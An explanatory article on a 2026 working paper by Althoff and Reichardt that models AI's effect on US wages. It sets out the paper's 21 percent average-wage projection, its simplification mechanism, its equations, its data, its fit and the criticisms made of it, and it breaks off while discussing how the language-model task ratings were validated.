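# The Stanford paper finding that AI raises average wages by 21 percent and reduces wage inequality

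## What did the paper claim, and what kind of claim is it?

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2026) is an economics paper about how artificial intelligence affects pay. Lukas Althoff, an assistant professor of economics at Stanford University, wrote it with Hugo Reichardt of the research centre CREI and the Barcelona School of Economics. They built a mathematical model of the American labour market, gave it estimates of what AI can do in thousands of tasks, and computed the wages that would result. The version that made the news is dated January 13, 2026.

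In the abstract of that version, Althoff and Reichardt wrote that AI "substantially reduces wage inequality while raising average wages by 21 percent." They attributed all of the fall in inequality to a mechanism they call simplification, in which AI lowers the skill that a task requires, so people who were not skilled enough before can compete for the job. They added that their model's predictions are consistent with recent labour-market data. In the body of the paper, quoted by Fox Business in *AI raises average wages by 21% and 'substantially reduces' wage inequality*, they put the welfare gain for most people entering the labour market at the equivalent of a permanent raise of 26 to 34 percent.

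This is a working paper, which economists circulate before a journal has refereed and accepted it. CESifo, a research network based in Munich, issued the January version as number 12403 in its series. The IZA Institute of Labor Economics, which runs a similar series, states in a standard notice on its papers that they often represent preliminary work and that a revised version may exist (see, for example, Aziz and Cortes (2021), *Between-Group Inequality May Decline despite a Rising Skill Premium*).

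Althoff and Reichardt have revised their estimate of the average gain. It was 24 percent in their November 2025 draft. In their June 2026 version, it is 28 percent in the middle of three scenarios, or 0.3 percent after counting the cost of adopting AI.

### Tasks, occupations and prices

In this literature, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a report or reading a scan. In the November 2025 draft, a telemarketer's job consists of 12 tasks, all of which generative AI could do alone. A radiologist's regular work consists of 29, of which AI could do four. Economists study tasks rather than whole jobs because asking whether AI will replace radiologists overlooks the 25 tasks that still need one.

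*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews this way of modelling an economy. Production requires many tasks, and each can be done by machines or by workers with different sets of skills. Who does what depends on comparative advantage, the second half of Althoff and Reichardt's title. Suppose Ana writes reports three times as fast as Ben but does sums only slightly faster. Her lead is larger in writing, so the two of them produce most if she writes and he does the sums. If AI then lets Ben write nearly as fast as Ana, her lead shrinks, and so does the extra pay that writing brought her.

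This channel is called simplification, and the "lower-skill workers" it helps are people with low scores on the skills in question, who do not necessarily hold low-paid jobs. Technology can also make every worker faster at a task (augmentation) or do the task without a worker (automation). Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo count the creation of new tasks as a further channel. Althoff and Reichardt leave it out of their AI estimates because, as they explain in the June 2026 version, it is hard to measure what the new tasks and their skill requirements might be.

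Faster work does not raise pay one for one, because prices respond. If AI doubles what each bookkeeper can produce, the supply of bookkeeping rises and its price falls. Some bookkeepers then move to other occupations, which lowers pay there. A general equilibrium analysis follows these reactions until they settle. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, each occupation sells its own product, and workers choose occupations based on the prices of those products. A computer adjusts the prices until buyers want exactly what the workers produce. An experiment that gives AI to one firm's staff will miss most of these effects, because one firm's staff have little effect on prices.

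Once the reactions are complete, the economy is in a steady state. People still start work and retire, but prices, wages and the share of workers in each occupation no longer change.

### What the 21 percent compares

Althoff and Reichardt solve for two steady states, one without AI and one in which every worker uses it. Write *w*₀ for the average wage in the first and *w*₁ for the average wage in the second. The headline figure is then

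*w*₁ / *w*₀ − 1 = 0.21.

Both averages come from the model. Nobody has observed AI raising pay by 21 percent, and the authors do not claim otherwise. They separately examined what has happened to pay so far, using American survey data from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the November 2025 draft, they reported no meaningful effects on wages but some movement in employment, which they called suggestive evidence.

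The 21 percent figure also has no date attached. Careers in the model last 40 years, from age 25 to 64, so it would take 40 years after AI arrives for everyone in the workforce to have spent their whole career with it. Much of the change could come sooner, but if the gain arrived evenly over those 40 years, it would add about half a percent a year to wages, which would be very hard to notice in anyone's pay.

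The projection compares wages in an economy with AI to wages in the same economy without it, holding everything else fixed, rather than this year's wages to a later year's. Real wages could stagnate for other reasons and the projection could still be right, if they would have fallen without AI. They could also rise by 21 percent for reasons unrelated to AI. Only one of the two economies will ever exist, so no future statistic can show by itself whether the projection was right.

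The main measure of inequality in the June 2026 version is the 90–10 ratio, which is the wage of a worker who earns more than 90 percent of others divided by the wage of one who earns more than 10 percent. In a made-up example, if those two workers earn $60 and $15 an hour, the ratio is 4. If AI raises their wages to $62 and $20, the ratio falls to 3.1, so average wages can rise and inequality can fall without top earners losing money. The January abstract described the fall in inequality only with the word "substantially" and gave no number.

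The wage bill measures an occupation's importance by multiplying the number of people employed in it by their average wage. It is easy to misread because it can rise while the average wage falls. An occupation of 100,000 people averaging $50,000 a year has a wage bill of $5 billion. Suppose AI makes the work easier, 20,000 more people take it up, and average pay falls to $45,000. The wage bill has grown to $5.4 billion, but the average wage has dropped by a tenth. Something like this happens in the model. In the January text, as quoted by Fox Business, average wages fall for architects, engineers and executives even as the overall average rises.

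The welfare figure of 26 to 34 percent is larger than the wage gain. It is the permanent raise, in whatever occupation a person chose, that would leave someone starting work as well off as the arrival of AI does. Althoff and Reichardt measure well-being by the logarithm of the wage, adjusted for how attractive an occupation is and for the cost of switching between occupations. With a logarithm, equal percentage raises are worth the same to rich and poor, so a raise of a given dollar amount is worth more to the poor.

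Suppose a school-leaver has an even chance of earning $20 or $60 an hour, and AI raises the lower wage to $30 but leaves the higher one unchanged. The average wage rises from $40 to $45, a gain of 12.5 percent. On the logarithmic scale, her even chance of a 50 percent raise is worth as much to her as a certain raise of about 22 percent (the square root of 1.5 is 1.22). Gains concentrated at the bottom therefore raise welfare by more than they raise the average wage. The January figure of 26 to 34 percent applies to people at the start of their careers. It does not estimate the effect on a 55-year-old bookkeeper who has to change occupation.

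### From the abstract to the headlines

Fox Business reported the result in the present tense, "AI raises average wages by 21%", which a reader could easily take to mean that pay had already gone up. The wording came from the abstract, and economists routinely use the present tense to describe what happens inside a model. In the abstract, the claim follows a sentence where the authors say they "use the quantified model" to study AI. Fox Business also quotes that sentence, but well below the headline.

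David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the findings a "narrative violation" on X, meaning that they contradict the accepted story. There were two accepted stories, and the paper bears on them very differently.

Katz (2025) notes in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that US wage inequality rose substantially from 1980 to around 2015, and that the spread of technologies such as electrification and computers has often favoured better-educated workers. Many people expected AI to continue this pattern. The Stanford paper challenges that expectation with a model in which AI reduces wage inequality, and this is probably why the paper spread so widely.

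The other story is that AI will cause mass unemployment. In *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a 'giant wave of unemployment'*, Quartz reported Sacks's attack on a "doomer cult" that predicts mass job loss, and contrasted it with a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that unemployment could reach 20 percent. The paper's result is not evidence against Amodei's warning because, as the authors acknowledge in the June 2026 version, the model contains no unemployment. In the model, a worker whose tasks disappear moves to another occupation.

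Other early readers were more exact. *AI, labor markets, and wages*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted the abstract and called the paper "new and optimistic". Goran Lazarevski, an economist who designs AI systems at the drug company Pfizer, thought the conclusions were badly wrong. But in *The Great AI Displacement* (2026), he correctly wrote that the authors estimate the effect of a "hypothetical full implementation" of the best language models of 2024 across the US economy.

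By the summer Althoff was describing the work in much the same way. In Stanford University's *Lower-skilled workers could earn more in an AI world* (2026), he called it "the more optimistic case" for AI's effect on inequality and spoke of "more disciplined predictions". In September, Hale's *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* (2026) described research that seemed to contradict the January headlines. Wages could grow more slowly now and still be higher in a distant steady state, though slower growth now would not make that long-run gain easier to believe.

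### "Just a model"

Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information, was an early critic of the paper. In a radio interview reported in *Can artificial intelligence reduce wage inequality?* (Hindi, 2026), he called the paper's framework interesting but "ultimately just a model", and thought its "rickety assumptions" left the conclusion not credible. He also pointed out that dozens or possibly hundreds of studies look at the same problem from different angles, and that researchers have to weigh them together.

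Any figure for wages in an economy that does not exist yet has to come from a model, whether it is written down or only a hunch. This applies to gloomy forecasts too, so being "just a model" is not enough alone to dismiss a result. Writing a model down lets other people see which assumptions produce its results. Althoff and Reichardt can switch off simplification in their model, which nobody can do in a real country, then recompute every wage and see how inequality changes. They used exercises of this kind to trace the equalizing effect to simplification.

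Such an exercise shows where wages would end up if tasks, skills and markets work as the equations describe, and if AI can do what the inputs assume. The first assumption is more credible if the model reproduces facts it was not tuned to match. In this model, a worker has a 92 percent chance of staying in the same broad occupational group from one year to the next. The figure in US survey data is 94 percent, and the authors did not use it to tune the model. This is decent evidence that the model describes how people moved between jobs before AI. It is not evidence for the second assumption, because data on past careers cannot show how much skill AI will take out of a task.

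Toyama's charge that the assumptions are rickety is the part of his objection that could overturn the result, but in Hindi's account he does not say which assumptions he means. Lazarevski objects to a specific one, that firms compete for workers so hard that each worker's wage equals the value of what he or she adds to production. Under that assumption, higher productivity raises pay. He argues that if employers have the upper hand in bargaining, they will keep part of the gain, and a larger part where workers are easy to replace. Simplification, which narrows the wage gap in the model, makes workers easier to replace, so on his account it could widen the gap in practice.

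## How does the model turn tasks and skills into wages?

Althoff and Reichardt give every worker a numerical level in manual, math, social, technical and verbal skill, and every task a required level in each. The gap between the worker's levels and the task's requirements determines how well the worker does the task and how much they learn from it, and wages depend on both. The core equations have not changed since the November 2025 draft, and the parameter values here come from the June 2026 version.

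Skill levels run from 1 to 7 on a scale from O*NET, the leading database of American occupations. In reading comprehension, someone at level 2 can follow step-by-step instructions for filling in a form. Someone at level 4 can understand a management email about new personnel policies, and someone at level 6 can read a journal article about surgery.

### Productivity in a single task

For each skill *s*, write *h*ₛ for the worker's level and *r*ₛ for the level the task requires. The shortfall *d*ₛ is *r*ₛ − *h*ₛ if the worker is below the requirement, and zero otherwise. The worker's productivity in the task is

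*f* = ∏ₛ *h*ₛ^(*ω*ₛ) · exp(−*η* · *d*ₛ²)

where ∏ₛ means that the results for the five skills multiply together. Lise and Postel-Vinay (2020), in *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation*, used a similar function to study how workers end up in jobs that suit their skills.

The factor *h*ₛ^(*ω*ₛ) measures how much each skill raises productivity in general. Its exponent is 0.79 for math, 0.55 for social skill, 0.36 for verbal, 0.33 for manual and 0.22 for technical. Someone with 1 percent more math skill is therefore about 0.79 percent more productive at every task, including tasks that involve no math. AI doesn't change this factor, so people with higher skills still produce and earn more, however far AI lowers the skill requirements of tasks.

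The exponential factor lowers productivity when a worker is underqualified. Althoff and Reichardt estimated *η* at 0.044 from data on American careers. The shortfall is squared, so each further level reduces productivity by more than the one before. A shortfall of one level lowers productivity by 4 percent, two levels by 16 percent and three levels by 33 percent.

A worker at level 3 whose task requires level 5 is exp(−0.044 × 2²) = 0.84 times as productive as they would be without the shortfall, a loss of 16 percent. If AI cuts the requirement to 4, the shortfall is one level and the loss is about 4 percent, so the worker's productivity rises by 14 percent (0.957 / 0.839 = 1.14). A worker at level 5 already met the requirement and gains nothing.

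But the estimated model has very few people at level 5. Workers starting their careers average 3.11 in each skill, and about two-thirds of them are between 2.9 and 3.3. When AI cuts a requirement from 5 to 4, nearly all of them gain, and the less skilled gain somewhat more, 15 percent at level 2.9 compared with 11 percent at level 3.3. The equalizing effect comes from adding up many modest differences like this one across five skills and thousands of tasks.

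The effect of simplification also depends on how many people fall short of what their work requires, since it can only help those who do. Lise and Postel-Vinay found that people entering the labor market seemed to have much more cognitive and interpersonal skill than most jobs required. If that is right, lowering the requirements would help fewer people than Althoff and Reichardt's model implies. The two findings may be compatible, because Lise and Postel-Vinay measured the requirements of whole jobs, and a job with modest requirements on average can still include a few tasks that are too hard for the person doing it.

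### From tasks to a wage

An occupation's output combines the output of its tasks, and the tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. For example, a lawyer who drafts contracts quickly but never reads the other side's contracts produces little useful work. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, *ρ*, measures how easily one task can replace another. The authors set it at 0.49, where values below 1 make tasks complements and values above 1 make them substitutes.

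Firms decide how workers divide their time, and they choose the split that yields the most output. With complements, this means giving a worker more time for the tasks they are slow at. Consider a job made up of two equally important tasks, a hard one that requires level 5 and an easy one that requires level 3. Nora, at level 5, splits her time evenly. Sam, at level 3, is 16 percent less productive at the hard task, so his firm has him spend 52 percent of his time on it. Overall he produces 9 percent less than Nora. (This leaves out the general reward for skill, which would widen the gap but which AI does not change.)

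Competition between firms then pushes each worker's wage up to their marginal product, the revenue they bring in minus the cost of any AI that does part of the job. This is the assumption that Lazarevski disputes. For a given worker in a given occupation, the wage is

*w* = *p* · *Γ*^(1/(1−*ρ*)) · [ Σₜ *θ*ₜ · (*γ*ₜ · *f*ₜ)^(*ρ*−1) ]^(1/(*ρ*−1))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *p* is the price of what the occupation produces.
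- *Γ* is the labor share, the part of the occupation's revenue that goes to workers. The rest pays for AI.
- *θ*ₜ is the importance of task *t* in the occupation. Before AI, these weights add up to 1.
- *γ*ₜ is how productive people in general are at task *t*. It is the same for everyone.
- *f*ₜ is the productivity of this particular worker in task *t*, from the function above.

The sum covers only the tasks that people still do. The expression in square brackets, with its exponent, works like an average of the worker's productivity across those tasks, except that low productivity in one task lowers it more than equally high productivity in another raises it. Before AI, *Γ* equals 1 and the wage is the price times this average.

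### Where AI enters

Each of the three channels changes a different part of the wage equation. Augmentation raises *γ*ₜ. Automation takes tasks out of the sum and lowers *Γ*, because some of the revenue now pays for AI. Simplification lowers the requirement *r*ₛ inside *f*ₜ.

The effects on Nora and Sam are easy to compute if the price of their product stays the same. In this example, Nora's wage before AI is 100, and AI does an automated task for 27 percent less than a worker would, which is the saving Althoff and Reichardt use.

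| What AI does | Nora's wage | Sam's wage | Sam's gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| Augmentation: everyone is 25 percent more productive at the hard task | 111 | 102 | 8% |
| Automation of the hard task | 116 | 116 | 0% |
| Automation of the easy task | 116 | 98 | 16% |
| Simplification: the hard task requires level 4 | 100 | 98 | 2% |

Augmentation barely changes the wage gap. It multiplies both workers' productivity in the task by the same factor, and Sam gains slightly more only because he spends more time on that task.

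Automation can close the gap or nearly double it, depending on which task AI takes over. If AI takes over the hard task, Sam's weakness no longer matters, but if it takes over the easy one, he spends all his time on what he does worst. Althoff and Reichardt call such effects "indirect simplification", and augmentation can cause them too. They estimate that these effects are small for AI. They would be large only if the tasks that AI speeds up or takes over required much more or much less skill than the rest of the occupation.

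Simplification is the only channel that directly favors lower-skill workers. It acts on the shortfall, so workers with the largest shortfalls gain the most, whichever tasks AI affects.

In the model, automation raises both workers' pay even though AI takes over some of their tasks. In the moderate scenario, AI can automate 22 percent of tasks. In an occupation where those tasks carry 22 percent of the weight, people put all their time into the remaining tasks, and the equations give 33 percent more output per worker. About 20 percent of the revenue pays for AI, which leaves the worker with 7 percent more than before if the price does not change. All of that 7 percent comes from AI being cheaper than labor, so the equations would give no raise if AI cost as much as the workers it replaced.

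### Choosing an occupation

Every year, each worker picks one of 93 occupations. They choose the one with the highest value of

log *w* + log *ε* + *μ* − *κ* + *β* · *V*

where *w* is the wage they would earn there, *ε* is a random shock to how productive they would be in that occupation this year, and *μ* measures how pleasant the work is. The cost *κ* applies only to people who change occupation. *V* is the value of the rest of their career if they make this choice, and *β* is the weight they put on it.

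Pay strongly affects which occupation people switch to. A worker choosing between two new occupations that are otherwise equally attractive is about 2.5 times as likely to pick the one that pays 5 percent more. But most people do not switch, because switching is as unpleasant as losing 29 percent of a year's pay. If pay and prospects were the same everywhere, about 87 percent of workers would stay in their occupation from one year to the next.

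Learning enters the model through the career value *V*. A worker may accept lower pay to enter an occupation that teaches a lot, because it leads to higher wages later. In the model, *β* is 0.78, which makes people quite impatient. At this value, a young worker would give up at most about 3.5 percent of this year's pay for a 1 percent raise in every later year.

### How prices respond

Workers spend everything they earn on what the occupations produce. How far an occupation's price falls when its output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between occupations, *σ*, which Althoff and Reichardt set at 1.57, the midpoint of two earlier estimates. If an occupation's output rises by 10 percent while the others stay the same, its relative price changes by a factor of

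1.10^(−1/1.57) = 0.94

which is a fall of about 6 percent.

The effect on pay depends on where the extra output comes from. If the same people become 10 percent more productive, each of them sells 10 percent more at a price 6 percent lower and earns about 3.5 percent more. If 10 percent more people join the occupation, each worker still sells the same amount, so everyone's pay falls by about 6 percent.

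When AI simplifies an occupation, more people can enter it, so the occupation can grow while its average wage falls. Suppose that AI lowers the requirements and that the newcomers, equal to 10 percent of the original workforce, are each 90 percent as productive as the people already there. Output rises by 9 percent and its price falls by a little over 5 percent. Incumbents who already met the requirements see their pay fall by the same percentage, with no offsetting gain. The average wage falls by 6 percent because it now includes the newcomers' lower pay.

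Pay rises in the occupations the newcomers left. If a tenth of the cleaners leave for other work, the relative price of cleaning goes up by about 7 percent, and so does the pay of those who stay. Simplification therefore narrows inequality in two ways. Within an occupation, it brings the productivity of lower-skill workers closer to that of their more skilled colleagues. Between occupations, it lowers the price of work that used to require a lot of skill, relative to the price of work that never did.

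In the model, automation changes how many people work in an occupation much more than what they earn, mostly by pushing people out. If AI automates 22 percent of the work in the occupation from the earlier example and doesn't affect any other occupation, output per worker rises by 33 percent. If nobody left, the price of that output would fall by 17 percent and wages by 11 percent, despite the cost savings. Pay would return to its old level only if about 17 percent of the workers left, and people in the model do leave occupations that pay them less than they could earn elsewhere.

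Augmentation can also lower pay. *Tasks At Work* warns that making workers more productive in some of their tasks can reduce their real wages, especially when demand for those tasks is inelastic. This does not happen with an elasticity of 1.57, because a producer who sells more always takes in more revenue. Althoff and Reichardt also tried a more detailed version of demand, in which the elasticity between occupations within an industry is only 0.90. In that version, workers who become 10 percent more productive lose about 1 percent of their pay relative to other occupations in the same industry, unless some of them leave the occupation.

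A computer program finds prices that fit all these choices together, starting from a guess. It works backwards from age 64, when workers have no future left to consider, to calculate how they would choose at every earlier age. It then simulates careers, adds up what each occupation produces, corrects its guess and repeats these steps until the prices stop changing.

### Easier tasks teach less

Workers in the model learn by doing tasks that are too hard for them. For each skill, their level next year is

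*h*′ = (1 − *δ*) · *h* + Σₜ *ℓ*ₜ · *d*ₜ · exp(−*λ* · *d*ₜ)

Here *h* is this year's level, *ℓ*ₜ is the share of time the worker spends on task *t*, and *d*ₜ is the worker's shortfall in that task. The parameter *λ* controls how quickly a task becomes too hard to learn from, and *δ* is the rate at which skills fade.

A worker learns nothing from a task that requires no more than their current skill level, a good deal from one slightly above that level, and little from one far above it. Learning is greatest when the shortfall, the gap between the level required and the worker's own, equals 1/*λ*. The worker learns 82 percent of that maximum at half that shortfall, 74 percent at twice that shortfall, and 20 percent at four times that shortfall.

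*λ* is 3.50 for the quarter of workers with the lowest scores on a military aptitude test and 2.67 for the quarter with the highest. The top quarter can learn up to 31 percent more from a task in a year than the bottom quarter can, and the tasks they learn most from are further above their current skills.

By this rule, a lower requirement can speed up learning or slow it down. Someone whose skills were far below the old requirement learns more once AI brings the task within reach. Someone who was only slightly below it may fully meet the new requirement and stop learning from the task. In the moderate scenario, the losses outweigh the gains, and the average verbal level across the workforce falls from 3.58 to 3.34 and the average technical level from 3.40 to 3.23, with smaller declines in the other three skills. On its own, simplification lowers average wages by 3 percent, even though it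 never makes anyone less productive at a task they already do. Althoff and Reichardt attribute this to lost opportunities for learning. People also have less reason to choose occupations that build skills, because AI has reduced the pay for those skills.

Firms in the model do nothing to slow this decline. A firm cannot commit to giving trainees instructive work, so trainees have no reason to accept lower pay in return for a promise of it, and the firm assigns whatever tasks produce the most today. In the November 2025 draft, Althoff and Reichardt noted that ignoring learning when assigning tasks greatly reduces the computation the model needs. This assumption is not entirely realistic, because apprenticeships and medical residencies offer training at reduced pay. If employers kept some hard tasks for beginners, AI would erode skills by less than the model predicts.

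The Stanford paper cites *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) as evidence that AI can slow learning. In that experiment, 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

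The result points in the direction the model assumes, but the mechanism is somewhat different. The assistant could write the complete solution, so some participants handed the task over instead of doing an easier version of it. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns of use, whose average quiz scores ranged from 24 to 86 percent. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions were among those who learned most. In the model, what people learn depends only on the shortfall, not on how they use AI. A half-hour task with one library also cannot show how much skill people would fail to build over 40 years.

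The model may also understate the damage. With *δ* at 0.0003, an unused skill fades by only about 1 percent over a career, so AI can keep people from learning but has little effect on the skills they already have. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's model, overqualified workers' skills decline towards the level their jobs require. Under that rule, easier tasks would also reduce existing skills, and average wages would probably rise by less.

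## Where do the model's numbers come from?

The numbers in these equations describe either workers or AI, and the evidence is much better for workers. Althoff and Reichardt have about four decades of wages and job histories for workers, but for AI they rely mostly on the answers of language models to questions about thousands of tasks. (The figures here are those of the June 2026 version.)

### One generation of American workers

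The wages and careers come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79), for which the US government has interviewed the same people since 1979, when they were aged 14 to 22. Althoff and Reichardt follow them from age 25 to the 2022 survey, using the dates, occupation, hourly wage and weekly hours of every job. They keep only people who never went more than 18 months between jobs. This leaves out most people who spent years unemployed, ill or raising children, who may well find it harder to change occupation than those who remain in the sample.

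Four of the five skill measures come from the US military's aptitude test, which members of the cohort took when they were young. The fifth comes from questionnaires. To measure the skills that tasks require, Althoff and Reichardt sort 28 of O*NET's 35 skills into the same five groups.

| Skill | How the survey measures it in people | What it covers in tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Tests of auto and shop information and of mechanical comprehension | Selecting, installing, maintaining and repairing equipment |
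| Math | Tests of mathematics knowledge and arithmetic reasoning | Mathematics |
| Social | Questions on sociability (as a young adult and at age 6), self-esteem and sense of control over one's life | Eight skills, including negotiation, persuasion and instructing |
| Technical | Tests of general science and electronics information | Twelve skills, including programming, complex problem solving, and judgment and decision making |
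| Verbal | Tests of paragraph comprehension and word knowledge | Reading comprehension, speaking and writing |

The two definitions fit well for math and verbal skill, but less well for technical skill. For example, a lawyer's judgment counts as technical, and the model estimates it from what she knew about science and electronics as a young woman. Such test scores correlate with many other abilities, so the measure has some value, but it is a rough guide to who would fall short in work that depends on judgment.

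### What wages reveal about skills

The tests only rank people. They can place someone at the 40th percentile in verbal skill, but not at level 3 on O*NET's scale. To convert ranks into levels, Althoff and Reichardt assume that beginners' skills follow a flexible bell-like curve (a Beta distribution), the same for all five skills, and choose the curve that best explains people's wages and occupations. The number of workers who fall short of what their tasks require is therefore inferred from wages and occupations, not measured by testing people on those tasks. The equalizing effect depends on this number, so this is one of the more important weak points in the evidence.

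The survey also tested people only once, so Althoff and Reichardt estimate skills in later years by applying the learning equation to each person's job history, one year at a time. Suppose two people start with the same scores, and one spends ten years in demanding work and the other in easy work. If the first then earns more, even when both work in the same occupation, the model attributes the difference to skills learned on the job. Althoff and Reichardt choose the learning rates that best fit such differences in pay.

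Once every worker has a skill level for every year, a linear regression gives most of the rest:

log *w* ≈ log *p* + Σₛ *ω*ₛ · log *h*ₛ − *η* · *D*

Here *D* is the sum of the worker's squared shortfalls in the five skills, averaged over the occupation's tasks and weighted by their importance. Everyone in an occupation faces the same price *p*, so comparing colleagues with different skills shows how much each skill is worth in general. The estimate of *η* comes from the extra pay workers lose when their skills are below what the tasks require.

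People tend to choose occupations they happen to be good at, so their wages overstate what a typical person with the same scores would earn there. Althoff and Reichardt correct for this using the probability that someone with the worker's background would have chosen the occupation. In their model, a worker in an occupation they had a 1 percent chance of choosing is typically about 28 percent more productive there than their skills alone would imply, compared with about 4 percent if the chance was 50 percent.

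The estimated cost of changing occupation comes from the choices of workers at the end of their careers. Their decisions are much easier to compute because they have no future jobs to plan for. The estimate of *κ*, 0.34, is equivalent to losing 29 percent of a year's pay (1 − e^(−0.34) = 0.29). The model applies the same cost to 26-year-olds, who usually have less to give up.

The paper estimates the penalty for falling short, *η*, at 0.044, with a standard error of 0.002. Two other ways of estimating it give 0.043 and 0.042. But the paper's standard errors do not include uncertainty about the learning rates, the skill distribution or the tasks' skill requirements. O*NET publishes skill requirements only for whole occupations, so the requirements for single tasks come from language models. Errors in the language models' ratings therefore affect the estimates for workers as well as those for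 AI.

### Values from other studies

Althoff and Reichardt took several values from earlier research because their own data could not supply them. The elasticity between tasks, 0.49, comes from Anders Humlum's study of robot adoption in Denmark. The elasticity between occupations, 1.57, is based on two estimates, 1.34 and 1.81, from studies of the American labor market. Varying either elasticity within a reasonable range seems unlikely to change the results much. When the number of people in an occupation grows by 10 percent, its price falls by 6 percent with an elasticity of 1.57, compared with 7 percent at 1.34 and 5 percent at 1.81.

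The cost saving from automation matters more than the elasticity between tasks. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, derived a saving of 27 percent from early experiments with generative AI, and Althoff and Reichardt apply it to every task that AI can automate. In the earlier example, where AI automates 22 percent of an occupation's work, the 7 percent raise would shrink to 2 percent if the saving were 10 percent and grow to 14 percent if it were 50 percent. If the saving stays at 27 percent, any elasticity from 0 to 1 gives a raise of 6 or 7 percent.

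Using a single cost saving for every automated task is a strong simplification. Software that drafts a routine letter may cost almost nothing compared with a clerk's time, while an AI system that reads medical scans needs approval, maintenance and someone to take responsibility for its mistakes. A much larger saving on the cheapest tasks to automate would raise wages in the model, but the low prices would also make more firms willing to automate.

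### Where the model misses

To test the fit, Althoff and Reichardt simulated 100,000 workers in an economy without AI and compared their wages with those in the survey.

| Measure of inequality | Survey | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90–10 ratio | 4.01 | 2.96 |
| 90–50 ratio (a high wage compared with the middle one) | 2.13 | 1.83 |
| 75–25 ratio | 2.04 | 1.84 |
| Share of wages going to the top 10 percent | 26% | 20% |
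| Share of wages going to the top 5 percent | 16% | 11% |
| Share of wages going to the top 1 percent | 5% | 2% |

The authors call the underestimate "quite limited" and give the 75–25 ratio as their example, which is the most favorable row in the table. The model's 90–10 ratio is about a quarter lower than the survey's, and the model understates inequality in both halves of the distribution. In the lower half, for example, the median wage is 1.88 times the wage at the 10th percentile in the survey (4.01 / 2.13) and 1.62 times in the model.

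The model is bound to show less wage inequality than the survey does. It leaves out differences in pay by region, race and gender, as Althoff and Reichardt point out, and people also misreport their earnings in surveys. How much inequality would fall depends on whether AI would shrink these missing differences too. In the moderate scenario, the model's 90–10 ratio falls by 24 percent. If the missing differences are unrelated to skill and AI doesn't change them, the ratio measured in the survey would still fall considerably, by about 18 percent, according to a rough calculation that treats wages as log-normal.

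The model's fit at the top of the wage distribution is a worse problem. In the survey, people in the top 1 percent earn about five times the average wage, but in the model they earn only about twice the average. The model has no superstar lawyers or highly paid chief executives, so we can't learn much from it about whether AI would make such people richer.

The equalizing effect also depends on people moving into occupations that AI has made easier. The model gets the amount of movement roughly right, with 14 percent of its workers changing detailed occupation in a given year, compared with 10 percent in US survey data. It is less accurate about where they go. Among workers who switch, the correlation between the model's transition probabilities (in logs) and the actual ones is 0.56 for moves between 22 broad groups and 0.20 for moves between the 93 detailed occupations. This means the model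 accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in the broad moves and 4 percent in the detailed ones. Althoff and Reichardt explain that occupations within a broad group require similar skills, which makes moves between them hard to predict. That is reasonable, but it is also a reason to trust the model's results for broad groups more than those for single occupations.

The model fits the data better on other comparisons. The correlation between an occupation's average skills in the model and in the survey is between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the skill. For average wages by occupation it is 0.92, but this is weaker evidence because the authors chose some of the model's values to match wages and employment by occupation. The model also gets total wage growth between the start of a career and about age 55 right, but puts too little of it in the early years and too much in the last ten. Young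 workers seem to learn faster in reality than in the model. If so, when AI takes away the chance to learn from hard tasks, more of the damage would come early in a career than the model predicts.

### Asking language models about 19,530 tasks

O*NET describes 19,530 tasks in 974 occupations. Althoff and Reichardt asked language models how much AI would help with each task. Their main results use Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and they used OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-4o as checks. Anyone can download Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss and, with the same settings, get exactly the same answers.

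The prompts cover the three channels separately:

- For time savings, the prompt asks what percentage of a worker's time generative AI would save on the task. The average answer in the moderate scenario is 25.2 percent, which means that a worker gets through about a third more work in an hour (1 / 0.748 = 1.34).
- For automation, the language model places the task on a five-step scale from no exposure to full exposure. Althoff and Reichardt count the top two steps as automatable, which requires AI to be able to complete at least 90 percent of the task's components. In the moderate scenario, 22.4 percent of tasks qualify.
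- For simplification, the prompt copies O*NET's own questionnaire, with its descriptions of levels 2, 4 and 6, and asks which level of a skill the task requires without AI and which with it. Repeating this for 35 skills takes 683,550 prompts per language model. On average, AI lowers the requirement by 23.9 percent in the moderate scenario, and the most common change is one level.

A 23.9 percent cut in skill requirements is large compared with the spread of skills in the model. For example, an average beginner is at level 3.11 in all five skills. If a task requires level 4 in each, AI lowers the requirement to 3.04, which removes the whole shortfall and makes the beginner 19 percent more productive.

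Time savings and simplification overlap, because a task that has become easier also takes less time. To avoid counting the same gain twice, Althoff and Reichardt subtract simplification's effect on the average worker's productivity from the total gain and count only the remainder as augmentation. If the language models overstated simplification, the estimate of augmentation would therefore be too low. Correcting the error would preserve much of the average productivity gain but not the fall in inequality, because augmentation does little to narrow wage gaps.

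The ratings may somewhat overstate how much AI lowers task requirements. Requesting the requirement without AI and with AI in the same prompt encourages the language model to give different answers. The authors chose this format to make the two answers consistent, and it probably does. But their method also allows for AI making tasks harder, for instance because someone has to check its work, and in the main ratings the average requirement doesn't rise for any of the 19,530 tasks.

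The 23.9 percent is also an average over all 35 O*NET skills, including the seven that Althoff and Reichardt left out of their five groups. Two of those seven, time management and critical thinking, are among the four skills that AI simplifies most, according to the ratings. The requirements used in the model may therefore fall by somewhat less than 23.9 percent.

### Do the ratings hold up?

Althoff and Reichardt compared the ratings with O*NET, human experts and experiments. For O*NET, they averaged the skill requirements of all tasks in each occupation and compared the result with O*NET's published level. The correlations for the five skills range from 0.79 for manual skill to 0.93 for verbal skill.

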